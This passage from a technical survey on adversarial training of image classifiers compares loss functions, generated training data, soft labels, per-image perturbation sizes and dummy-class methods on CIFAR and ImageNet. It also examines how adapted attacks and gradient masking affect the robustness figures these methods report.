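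Wang and colleagues' results also give an idea of how much the shorter training reduced accuracy. When they doubled both the number of epochs and the batch size for the same network, clean accuracy rose by 0.3 points and robust accuracy by 0.6. Adding 0.3 points to the middle column of the earlier table gives an effect of squared error on clean accuracy of roughly 1.0 to 1.5 points. This is consistent with the ResNet-18 results, where squared error gained 2.0 points with TRADES and nothing with Mądry and colleagues' method.

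A direct test would be to train the same network separately with each loss over the same range of $\beta$, using the same images and number of epochs. The results would show the best clean accuracy each loss achieves at a given level of robust accuracy.

### Better images, more images and longer training

Three of the researchers behind SCORE, including Pang, also worked on Wang and colleagues' paper. It follows the SCORE experiments in leaving out CutMix but attributes its gains to better generated images. Its main results use TRADES with $\beta=5$ and label smoothing, which lowers the target for the training label slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over the other labels.

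These networks clearly outperformed the ones trained with squared error when both used a million images and the same batch size and number of epochs. On CIFAR-10, the WideResNet-28-10 averaged 91.12% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy, both about 2.5 points higher than with squared error at $\beta=3$. On CIFAR-100, the WideResNet-70-16 reached 70.21% clean and 38.69% robust accuracy, compared with 65.56% and 33.05% for squared error.

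Part of the improvement came from the labels of the generated images. Wang and colleagues used the diffusion model to generate images for specified classes, so they knew each image's intended label. When they generated images without specifying a class, clean accuracy fell to 89.76% and robust accuracy to 62.45%. Image quality also affected robust accuracy, which dropped to 57.78% when the diffusion model used 5 denoising steps instead of 20 and its images matched real ones much less closely.

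Small training details affected accuracy about as much as the choice of loss did. Label smoothing of 0.1 raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points and robust accuracy by 0.5 points compared with no smoothing. This is another reason to be cautious about comparing a squared-error network with a KL network from a different paper.

The following networks all use the WideResNet-28-10 architecture and were tested on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255. The last column compares them with the 96.0% clean accuracy that Bunzel lists for the same architecture after ordinary training.

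| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no generated images (Wang and colleagues) | 84.55% | 54.37% | 11.5 points |
| TRADES, 1 million DDPM images (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 85.97% | 60.73% | 10.0 points |
| Squared error, $\beta=3$, same images (Pang and colleagues) | 88.61% | 61.04% | 7.4 points |
| TRADES, 1 million newer images (Wang and colleagues) | 91.12% | 63.35% | 4.9 points |
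| TRADES, 20 million newer images, longer training (Wang and colleagues) | 92.44% | 67.31% | 3.6 points |

Squared error and a lower $\beta$ together removed about a quarter of the baseline's gap in clean accuracy. Better images, used with a $\beta$ above 3 and without squared error, removed about half of it.

With 400 epochs of training, raising the number of generated images from 50,000 to 500,000 increased robust accuracy from 55.71% to 62.76%, but going from 500,000 to 50 million added only 1.8 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the network's limited capacity. With 20 million images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. The larger WideResNet-70-16, trained on 50 million images for 2,000 epochs, reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy.

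Generated images also stopped the overfitting that Pang and colleagues had tried to explain with SCORE. Without generated images, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 54.4% at the best epoch to 45.3% at the last. With 500,000 or more, it stayed almost constant to the end of training. Since the bias of the standard robust error exists even with unlimited data, this result suggests that a shortage of data is the main cause of the overfitting. It doesn't completely rule out the bias, because a network fits a larger training set less closely, and its training loss may never fall far enough for the bias to do harm.

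Other later work still uses KL divergence or focuses on data and scale. Cui and colleagues' *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024), one of the methods in Bunzel's survey, modifies KL divergence, as its title indicates. Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robustness grows with scale. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports that training a classifier to match a diffusion model's internal features improves results beyond those from generated images alone. It describes those features as diverse but only partially robust.

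### The most robust models

Bunzel's survey of July 2026 covers 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The newest model on the leaderboard at that time dated from 2024. These were the most robust models in each category:

| Dataset and perturbation | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
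| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and Swin-L is a large vision transformer. All four leading models use MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues (2024) that changes a network's internal features after training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the leading model has 4.6 points more clean accuracy and 11.9 points more robust accuracy than the WideResNet-70-16 trained with squared error at $\beta=3$.

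Which model ranks first on CIFAR-10 depends on the attack. Under the adapted attack that RobustBench records for the leading model, its accuracy is slightly below the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues measured for their own network with AutoAttack.

### Comparison with ordinary networks

Papers on robust classification often compare a new network only with earlier robust ones, which shows progress but not how much clean accuracy the network loses. For each of the 186 models, Bunzel therefore looked up the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture, or with a similar one if no such figure existed. These figures come from the original architecture papers and public collections of trained networks.

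The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. "Exact matches" includes only models with a published figure for the same architecture.

| Dataset and perturbation | Robust models | Gap, all matches | Gap, exact matches | Number of exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 | 7.92 | 41 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 | 4.04 | 9 |
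| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 | 13.96 | 10 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | 8.52 | 30 |

The gaps to the best ordinary network of any kind are larger, at 12.0 points on CIFAR-10 (at 8/255), 29.5 on CIFAR-100 and 17.9 on ImageNet. These gaps also reflect newer architectures and, in some cases, very large outside datasets, so the matched gaps better measure how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy.

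Of the 184 models with a match, 94 have only an approximate one, which Bunzel calls a proxy. For example, WideResNet-70-16 had no published ordinary accuracy, so he used WideResNet-40-8's. On CIFAR-10, using proxies makes little difference to the average.

On CIFAR-100 it makes a large difference, and the 17.47-point figure is probably too high. Bunzel places the most robust CIFAR-100 network, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34%, which is exactly his figure for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. Subtracting the 60.86% accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 from 2020 from the same 95.34% gives 34.48 points, the largest gap he reports for CIFAR-100.

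Such a high accuracy on CIFAR-100 is implausible for this architecture. *Wide Residual Networks* (2016) reports an error of 18.3% (81.7% accuracy) for the wider WideResNet-40-10. Compared with that figure, the most robust network loses 6.6 points instead of 20.2. The exact matches avoid this problem, but there are only ten of them, so the estimate of 13.96 points is also uncertain.

Some of the survey's captions also contradict its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the table gives an average of 87.49%. The tables agree with the accuracies in the original papers, so they are the safer source.

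The averages weight all models published from 2018 to 2024 equally, so they describe the field's history better than its current state. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust models published in 2020 had an average clean accuracy of 84.56%, compared with 91.42% for those published in 2024. The survey doesn't show how the gap has changed since then.

The matched gaps may also understate how much clean accuracy the newest robust models lose. Many of these models train on millions of generated images, while the figures for ordinary WideResNets come from a 2016 paper that used only the original data and simple augmentation. In two cases, one on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_2$ perturbations, the robust model beats its match by 0.4 points. But extra images also improve ordinary training, as Raghunathan and colleagues' self-training experiment showed. Estimating the remaining loss fairly would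 require training ordinary networks with the same generated images, architecture and training length as the robust ones.

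## Other changes to the training objective

The standard robust error combines a target, a perturbation set, a maximum and a loss. Pang and colleagues wanted to change the target, but for photographs they could only change the loss. Other researchers have used new targets at the perturbed points, chosen a separate perturbation size for each image, or relaxed the maximum. One group gave the classifier extra outputs. This seemed to improve clean and robust accuracy far more than any of the other changes, until a second group adapted the attack.

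### Copied labels as a source of noise

Adversarial training gives every perturbed image the label of the original. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that this produces wrong labels even when every original label is right. In their example, many identical training images certainly belong to class $y$, and the attack turns them into images that belong to $y$ with a probability of 0.9. Someone relabelling the attacked images would give 10% of them a label other than $y$. Adversarial training labels them all $y$, so Dong and colleagues count 10% of the labels as noise.

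They prove that, apart from sampling error, the share of noisy labels is at least the average total variation distance (half the $\ell_1$ distance) between the label distributions at $x$ and $x'$. The term $C$ in Pang and colleagues' bounds on SCORE is the largest average distance of this kind that an adversary can produce, so both papers study the same mismatch between label distributions.

For an attacker who knows the true label probabilities and takes one gradient step, Dong and colleagues derive the bound

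$$\text{noise}\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M-\text{sampling error}.$$

Here $q$ is the average true probability of the training labels, $L$ limits the slope of the label's true probability, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are its smallest and largest curvatures within $B(x)$. The bound suggests using more noise when perturbations are larger and when images are more ambiguous. But it requires $\sigma_m>0$, so the label's probability must curve upwards in every direction. This condition fails if even one kind of change, such as altering an irrelevant background, doesn't affect the label. The formula is therefore a poor guide to photographs, although the basic mismatch exists whenever the label probabilities change.

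Copied labels also differ from ordinary label noise. In the example, every copied label is $y$, which is still the most probable label, so a network that fits them outputs 1 instead of 0.9 but makes the right prediction. Random errors would do more harm because they would give nearly identical images different labels. Copied labels do this only where the attack moves images with different labels close together.

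Dong and colleagues tested their explanation on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They attacked the images once, using an adversarially trained network, then trained a WideResNet-28-5 normally on the resulting fixed set. The network clearly overfitted at $\epsilon=16/255$, but not when trained on the original images. Gaussian noise caused no overfitting even at 80/255, so large perturbations alone are not the cause. These results are consistent with label noise, but they don't show that the true label probabilities had changed. Adversarial perturbations add patterns that networks associate with a wrong class, and these patterns could conflict with the label copied from the original image even if the true probabilities stayed the same.

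Overfitting in adversarial training disappeared at small perturbation sizes. It also weakened when Dong and colleagues kept only the images that an ensemble of networks classified most confidently. SCORE's account of overfitting predicts this, because there is less to distort when labels are less ambiguous. But the images that networks classify confidently are also the easiest to learn, so the experiment can't show whether overfitting weakened because ambiguous labels were removed or because hard examples were.

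Wrong labels in the original dataset can make a classifier vulnerable if it memorises them. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved this in *How benign is benign overfitting?* and found such labels in CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Suppose the data lie in ten equally likely balls of radius $r$, each containing a single class, and 1% of the training labels are wrong. With about 5,300 training examples, there is a 95% chance that every ball contains a mislabelled one. A classifier that fits all the training labels can then have almost perfect clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy against perturbations of size $2r$ is zero, because every input is within $2r$ of a mislabelled example.

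Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks fail to fit some mislabeled images and some unusual images with correct labels. They attribute part of the loss of clean accuracy to the failure on unusual images, because test sets contain similar ones. This explanation would apply even if the label probabilities were constant within $B(x)$.

### Rectified labels

To reduce the mismatch, Dong and colleagues replace the copied label with a soft label, which spreads probability over several classes.

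1. Train a first network with ordinary adversarial training.
2. Attack validation images and use them to choose a temperature $T$ and a mixing weight $\lambda$.
3. Train a second network of the same design on attacked images. For each one, divide the first network's scores $z(x')$ by $T$ and convert them into probabilities.
4. Mix these probabilities with the original label and use the result as the target:

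$$\text{target}(x')=\lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(z(x')/T\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\text{onehot}(y).$$

On CIFAR-10 the procedure set $T=1.47$ and $\lambda=0.8$. With two classes, the target is 0.85 if the first network gives the training label a probability of 0.9 at $x'$, and 0.49 if it gives 0.3. The target depends on the perturbed point, as it does in SCORE, so the second network need not give the same output throughout $B(x)$. In this respect, rectified labels are closer to local equivariance than Pang and colleagues' squared error is.

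But there is little reason to think these targets equal $p_d(y|x')$. The validation step minimises cross-entropy on attacked images, whose only available labels are again copied ones. With copied labels, cross-entropy is lowest when the output at $x'$ matches the mixture of original labels among the images the attack moves there. This is the same weighted average that minimises the standard robust error. In the two-point example with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, it is 0.75 at both points. The validation step therefore favours the biased target that SCORE was meant to replace.

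Dong and colleagues also prove that an adversarially trained network approximates the true label distribution. Their proof covers the training images with $M$ small balls, and for $N$ images and $K$ classes the error bound contains the term

$$\sqrt{\frac{M K}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

or something larger, where $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. If each ball contains only one image, then $M=N$, and for ten classes and $\delta=0.05$ the term is 4.3. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound is empty. The term falls below 1 only with 19 or more images per ball. Photographs are too far apart for that at small radii, and larger balls increase the bound's other terms.

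The method nevertheless improved accuracy. These results are for a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. "Best" is the most robust checkpoint and "last" is the final one.

| Labels for attacked images | Clean accuracy (best) | Robust accuracy (best) | Robust accuracy (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 82.67% | 47.35% | 41.42% |
| Soft, fixed $T=2$ and $\lambda=0.5$ | 82.89% | 48.76% | 46.33% |
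| Rectified | 84.26% | 49.05% | 48.80% |

Rectified labels raised clean accuracy by 1.6 points and robust accuracy by 1.7, and almost eliminated overfitting. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 57.33% to 58.80% and robust accuracy from 24.79% to 26.36%.

As with squared error, the cause may be that badly fitted examples get less weight. In the two-class example, suppose both networks give the training label a probability of 0.3. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logit then has size $1-0.3=0.7$ with a copied label and $0.49-0.3=0.19$ with the soft target of 0.49. The hard example therefore has about a quarter of the influence it has with the copied label, whatever the true label distribution is.

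Wu, Wang and Chen introduced another soft-label method, annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR), in 2024. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe ADR's soft labels as reflecting how the label distribution shifts under attack. They list its CIFAR-10 results as 82.41% clean accuracy and 50.38% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Both ADR and rectified labels keep the full perturbation set and the worst-case search. Robustness claims for both are limited to measured robust accuracy.

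### A separate perturbation size for each image

The adaptive definitions of robustness reduce the required radius near the Bayes classifier's boundary. Several training methods do something similar near the boundary of the current network:

- Max-margin adversarial training (MMA), which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2020, estimates how far each correctly classified image lies from the boundary and adapts the perturbation size to that distance, with the aim of increasing it. It trains on misclassified images without perturbing them.
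- Helper-based adversarial training (HAT), by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), adds artificial "helper" examples that discourage the network from moving the boundary farther from an image than necessary.
- DAAT, by Yang and Xu (2022), uses an ordinarily trained network to choose a suitable perturbation size for each image.

GAIRAT, a method from 2021, gives images near the decision boundary more weight, rather than gentler treatment, because they are the easiest to attack. Wang and colleagues list its CIFAR-10 accuracy as 83.22% on clean images but only 33.35% under AutoAttack.

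One listing gives MMA 85.50% clean accuracy and 37.20% robust accuracy with a ResNet-18. *Robust Alignment* gives the same figures for a pre-activation ResNet-18, so at least one of the two listings is probably mistaken. On either network, MMA's robust accuracy is about ten points lower than that of standard adversarial training, and its clean accuracy is about three points higher.

When training uses a smaller perturbation for some images, the loss no longer covers all of $B(x)$ around them. If the network is robust at the full $\epsilon$ around these images, it must have learned this from other images. A fair test therefore uses the full $\epsilon$ for every test image, as the AutoAttack figures here do.

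### When the perturbation size matters

*Robust Alignment* tests directly whether images near the boundary need large perturbations. The experiment used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training at 8/255, and MMA's rule of leaving misclassified images unperturbed. A correctly classified training image was a boundary sample if an attack of only 0.8/255 could change its predicted label. The experiment reduced the perturbation for boundary samples to 0.8/255 or to zero and kept it unchanged for the other images.

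Reducing the perturbation for the boundary samples hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitable small perturbation raised clean accuracy. Reducing it for all the other images instead made robust accuracy fall sharply. The effect on clean accuracy shows that there are enough boundary samples to influence the network.

This result is not very surprising, because a network whose answer changes under a perturbation of 0.8/255 has little chance of withstanding one ten times as large. Training on these samples at full size therefore brings little robustness. The boundary samples also depend on the current network, since an image that one network barely classifies correctly may be easy for a larger one. The experiment doesn't show whether the label probabilities of these images really vary.

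The method built on this finding, robust alignment adversarial training (RAAT), uses smaller perturbations for boundary samples and adds a regulariser. Its stated aim is for the network's internal representation $h$ to change in proportion to the perturbation:

$$h\big(x+\mu(x'-x)\big)-h(x)=\mu\big(h(x')-h(x)\big)\quad\text{for } 0\le\mu\le1.$$

The predicted label should stay the same, but the network's representation may change with the image. This resembles local equivariance but doesn't use the true label distribution. A representation that never changes also satisfies the equation, since both sides are zero, so the definition alone doesn't rule out local invariance.

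The regulariser takes two randomly altered views $a$ and $b$ of the same training image, for example with different crops, and finds a perturbed version of each, $a'$ and $b'$. It then asks the network's output at a mixture of the perturbed views to match the same mixture of its outputs on the unperturbed views:

$$f\big(\lambda a'+(1-\lambda)b'\big)\approx\lambda f(a)+(1-\lambda)f(b).$$

If the outputs for a class are 0.9 at $a$ and 0.6 at $b$, the target halfway between $a'$ and $b'$ is 0.75. The output can therefore vary between views. But if $a=b$ and $a'=b'$, the condition becomes $f(a')\approx f(a)$, which is the TRADES penalty and requires local invariance.

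According to the paper's theorem on the regulariser, the penalty depends on the second and higher derivatives of the output as the perturbations shrink to zero. The first-order term cancels, so the penalty applies to curvature but not to a constant slope between the views. At the perturbation sizes used in training, the penalty still encourages local invariance.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RAAT raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%, averaged over three runs. The gain in robust accuracy was 3.2 points under a 100-step PGD attack, compared with 1.2 under AutoAttack, so the method looks better when tested with the weaker attack. With a WideResNet-28-10, RAAT raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.8 points and barely raised clean accuracy.

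### Training across a range of perturbation sizes

A single $\epsilon$ also has to serve every situation in which someone uses the classifier. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, train one network for many sizes by drawing $\epsilon$ at random from a distribution $\mathcal P$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb E_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal P}\Big[\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}L\big(f_\theta(x',\epsilon),y\big)\Big].$$

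The network receives $\epsilon$ as a second input. A small second network, which adds 4.6% to the parameter count, converts $\epsilon$ into a scale and a shift for each channel of the internal features. The same weights can then produce a sensitive classifier for $\epsilon=0$ and a smoother one for $\epsilon=8/255$.

Hou and Liu trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20-step PGD at several perturbation sizes. Their own network is in the last row.

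| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.09% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 91.11% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 88.51% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 84.07% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |
| Adversarial, random sizes | 87.59% | 78.58% | 67.01% | 39.21% |
| Random sizes, $\epsilon$ as an input | 93.85% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |

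The clean and robust accuracies in the last row come from different settings of $\epsilon$, the expected attack size that the network takes as an input. Clean accuracy is 93.85% with $\epsilon = 0$, and robust accuracy is 45.16% with $\epsilon = 8/255$. An adversary does not reveal the attack size, so if the user has to choose one setting in advance, the relevant comparison is between clean and robust accuracy at that setting. The network trained on random sizes without $\epsilon$ as an input is a single classifier, and its accuracies are a compromise between those of the fixed-size networks.

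The method lets users adjust the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness after training, so one network replaces several. This is useful when the threat is known. The worst-case claim holds only for attacks no larger than the chosen setting.

The baselines are also weak. In *Robust Alignment*, a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training kept 50.34% accuracy against a longer, 100-step PGD attack at 8/255, about seven points more than Hou and Liu's baseline. Hou and Liu trained for 200 epochs, so overfitting may explain the difference. Their claim to match a full set of specialised networks also does not always hold. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, their WideResNet-28-10 had 21.82% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for the network trained only at that perturbation size.

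Their networks trained with a fixed perturbation size are a useful baseline for methods that adapt the perturbation to each image. Lowering the training $\epsilon$ from 8/255 to 4/255 raised clean accuracy by 4.4 points and lowered robust accuracy by 6.5. A more elaborate method should achieve a better tradeoff.

### Results with the same network and attack

The following figures are all for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without additional images. Wang and colleagues collected the results for ADR, HAT and DAAT from the original papers.

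| Method | Changed part | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (*Robust Alignment*) | none | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| Adversarial training (Pang and colleagues) | none | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| TRADES with clipped squared error (Pang and colleagues) | loss | 83.75% | 49.57% |
| ADR | target | 82.41% | 50.38% |
| HAT | set | 84.90% | 49.08% |
| DAAT | set | 88.31% | 44.32% |
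| RAAT | set and regulariser | 83.69% | 47.94% |

The two runs of adversarial training differ by 1.65 points in robust accuracy, more than RAAT gained over its own baseline, so small differences between papers mean little. DAAT has the highest clean accuracy, 5.4 points above the first baseline, but its robust accuracy is 2.4 points lower. This looks like a better trade-off than lowering $\epsilon$ for every image, although Hou and Liu measured the effect of lowering $\epsilon$ with a weaker attack.

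Some gains attributed to a new objective may come from other training techniques, such as weight averaging, which uses an average of the network's weights over the course of training and leaves the objective unchanged. For a pre-activation ResNet-18, *Robust Alignment* lists 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy with standard adversarial training and weight averaging. Dong and colleagues' baseline without weight averaging had 82.67% and 47.35%. The difference is about as large as the effect of rectified labels.

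### Correctness on most of the perturbation set

Robey and colleagues (2022) relax the maximum. Under their definition of probabilistic robustness, a classifier is robust at $x$ if it errs on at most a small share $\rho$ of random perturbations:

$$\Pr_{x'\sim r(x)}\big[\hat c(x')\ne y\big]\le\rho.$$

Here $\hat c(x')$ is the predicted label and $r(x)$ is a probability distribution over $B(x)$, such as the uniform distribution. Training replaces the largest loss in $B(x)$ with the lowest level that the loss exceeds on at most a share $\rho$ of the perturbations. Because this level is hard to minimise directly, training minimises an upper bound on it, the average loss over the share $\rho$ of perturbations with the highest loss. At $\rho=1$ this bound is the average loss over all perturbations, and as $\rho$ approaches zero it approaches the usual maximum.

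Probabilistic robustness is much easier to check than worst-case robustness. If a classifier correctly labels 300 random perturbations of an image, one can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of all the allowed perturbations. But at $\rho=1\%$, a classifier can count as robust while failing on more than $10^{3777}$ of the $17^{3072}$ images in a CIFAR-10 perturbation set at 8/255.

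For example, the classifier for the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues averages 10,000 weak features. An adversary can fool it on almost every input by shifting each feature by 0.06. Random shifts of up to 0.06 mostly cancel out, so the resulting change in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.00035. The average is typically 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.01. At $\rho=1\%$ the classifier is therefore probabilistically robust on 99.8% of inputs.

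Later theoretical work, such as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that the relaxation avoids much of the loss in clean accuracy caused by robustness for some problem classes. Dobriban and colleagues' example with unequal Gaussian classes shows why worst-case robustness can reduce clean accuracy. With perturbations of $\ell_2$ length up to 0.5, the best threshold along the line between the means was 0.69 for clean accuracy and 1.39 for worst-case robustness.

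In 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation from that set is almost perpendicular to the line between the means. It moves an input along the line with a standard deviation of about 0.009, so only 1% of perturbations move it more than 0.021 towards the other class. With 0.021 in place of 0.5, the formula for the robust threshold gives 0.71, almost the same as for clean accuracy. The conflict nearly disappears because the classifier no longer has to withstand perturbations in the rare directions an adversary would choose.

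Probabilistic robustness is a reasonable aim for sensor noise or other disturbances that nobody chooses, but it does not protect against an attacker who can search $B(x)$ for a failure.

### Extra classes for attacked images

Wang and colleagues change the classifier's outputs. They observed that adversarially trained networks tend to fail on the same images. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10, each with a different method, and attacked the test images with 10-step PGD. More than 80% of the attacked images fooled either all four networks or none, and up to 40% fooled all four. They infer that it's too strict to require the same class for an image and its attacked version. But the four networks share an architecture and a training set, which could also explain why they fail on the same images. Each network also misclassifies about a fifth of the images before any attack, so the 40% probably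 includes many ordinary mistakes.

Their method, DUCAT, adds one dummy class for every real class. A CIFAR-10 network then has 20 outputs, including "cat" and "dummy cat". Writing $y$ for the real class and $\bar y$ for its dummy, the training loss with their settings is

$$\tfrac12 L\big(x,\;0.75\,y+0.25\,\bar y\big)+\tfrac12 L\big(x',\;\bar y\big).$$

The classifier should mostly assign clean images to the real class and attacked images to the dummy class. At test time, it picks the highest of the 20 scores and maps a dummy class back to its real one, so "dummy cat" counts as "cat". On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues switch to this loss only for the last 25 of 130 training epochs.

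With a ResNet-18, DUCAT raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%. No other method in this section comes close to improving both by this much.

Two of the paper's results are reasons for caution. When Wang and colleagues gave clean images only the real label and attacked images only the dummy label, the network did very well against 10-step PGD but collapsed under AutoAttack, because it had learned to recognise the attack used in training. The DUCAT network was also less accurate than the network without dummy classes (70.23% versus 73.02%) under attacks that aim at a randomly chosen real class.

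Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's weights and its 20 outputs but not which dummy belongs to which class, because they argue that this mapping is not part of the network. But an attacker with the weights could easily find the pairs by attacking a few cat pictures, for example, and noting which dummy score rises. The reported robustness therefore depends partly on the attacker not working out the mapping.

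Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, explain why AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of networks with dummy classes. AutoAttack tries to push the score of the true class below that of at least one other class. Suppose the scores are 5 for "cat", 4 for "dummy cat" and 1 for "dog". An attack that lowers "cat" to 3 meets this goal because "dummy cat" now has the highest score. But the classifier maps "dummy cat" back to "cat", so its answer is still correct.

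To cause a real mistake, an attack has to push both scores below that of another class. For true class $y$, dummy class $\bar y$ and scores $z$, the condition is

$$\max(z_y,z_{\bar y})<\max_{k\notin\{y,\bar y\}}z_k.$$

Yu and colleagues' attack therefore combines two cross-entropy losses, one for the true class with weight $\alpha=1/(1+e^{-c(z_y-z_{\bar y})})$ and one for the dummy class with weight $1-\alpha$. The class with the higher score has the larger weight. Weighting both losses worked better than attacking only the higher score at each step, and $c\approx2$ worked best for the main network. The attack also rescales the scores to avoid the rounding problems that Croce and Hein described.

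They tested the attack on networks trained with DUCAT combined with standard adversarial training or one of two variants of it, MART and Cons-AT. The last column shows results for the longest version of their attack, which has 1,000 steps. The "without dummy classes" figures are Wang and colleagues' AutoAttack results for the same training methods. All perturbations are 8/255 and all networks are ResNet-18.

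| Dataset and training | Without dummy classes, AutoAttack | With dummy classes, AutoAttack | With dummy classes, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, Cons-AT | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 25.02% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, Cons-AT | 25.39% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

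In all six cases, the adapted attack lowers robust accuracy below that of the corresponding network without dummy classes. For standard training on CIFAR-10, the apparent gain of 12 points becomes a loss of 17. A caption in Yu and colleagues' paper gives slightly different figures for this network, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the adapted attack, but the conclusion is the same. The adapted attack lowers accuracy more in three steps than AutoAttack does in 4,900.

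The gain in clean accuracy is real, because measuring it involves no attack. But DUCAT's 88.81% clean and 29.52% robust accuracy no longer look exceptional. Hou and Liu's network with ordinary adversarial training at 4/255 had 88.51% clean accuracy and 36.57% robust accuracy at 8/255, though against the weaker PGD attack. Wang and colleagues report 92.60% clean and 62.74% robust accuracy for DUCAT with a million generated images, but they again measured robustness with AutoAttack, so the robust figure is probably an overestimate.

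## Worst-case objectives and worst-case guarantees

"Worst-case" can describe a training objective, a test or a guarantee:

- A worst-case objective contains a maximum over $B(x)$, which PGD only approximates during training.
- A worst-case test searches $B(x)$ for a failure, as AutoAttack does.
- A worst-case guarantee is a proof, for one particular input, that no point of $B(x)$ changes the classifier's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs with such a proof.

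SCORE's definition includes the maximum over perturbations, and Pang and colleagues tested their networks with AutoAttack, but neither the definition nor the test proves that a network is robust on a particular photograph. TRADES and the methods that use soft labels or a separate perturbation size for each image don't provide such a proof either.

Tests and proofs can give very different figures for the same network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained at $\epsilon=2/255$, that had 73.26% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A verification program given up to 600 seconds per image proved robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. At 8/255 the figures were 41.62% and 0.0%. The program may have run out of time on the other images, so the missing proofs do not show that those images have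 adversarial examples, and the true robust accuracy remains almost unknown.

### When an attack overestimates robustness

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that a weak test can prefer the worse of two networks. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with TRADES, using $\beta=3$ and perturbations of 8/255, and repeated the training with different random seeds. Two of the runs gave these results:

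| Run | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

AutoAttack shows that the unstable network is only about half as robust as the regular one, although it appears both more accurate and more robust under PGD.

Square Attack uses no gradients, so it has less information than PGD and should not break many more images. If it does, the gradients PGD follows are probably misleading, a problem called gradient masking. Li and colleagues classed a run as unstable if accuracy under Square Attack was at least 8 points lower than under PGD. With batches of 256 images, all ten runs were unstable at $\beta=1$, seven of ten at $\beta=3$, and none at $\beta=6$. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. On CIFAR-10, only one run in six was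 unstable at $\beta=1$, and none were at $\beta=3$ or $\beta=6$.

They also measured how well the attack had converged. If PGD ends at the point $x^k$, the measure is

$$\max_{z\in B(x)}\big\langle z-x^k,\;\nabla_x L(x^k)\big\rangle .$$

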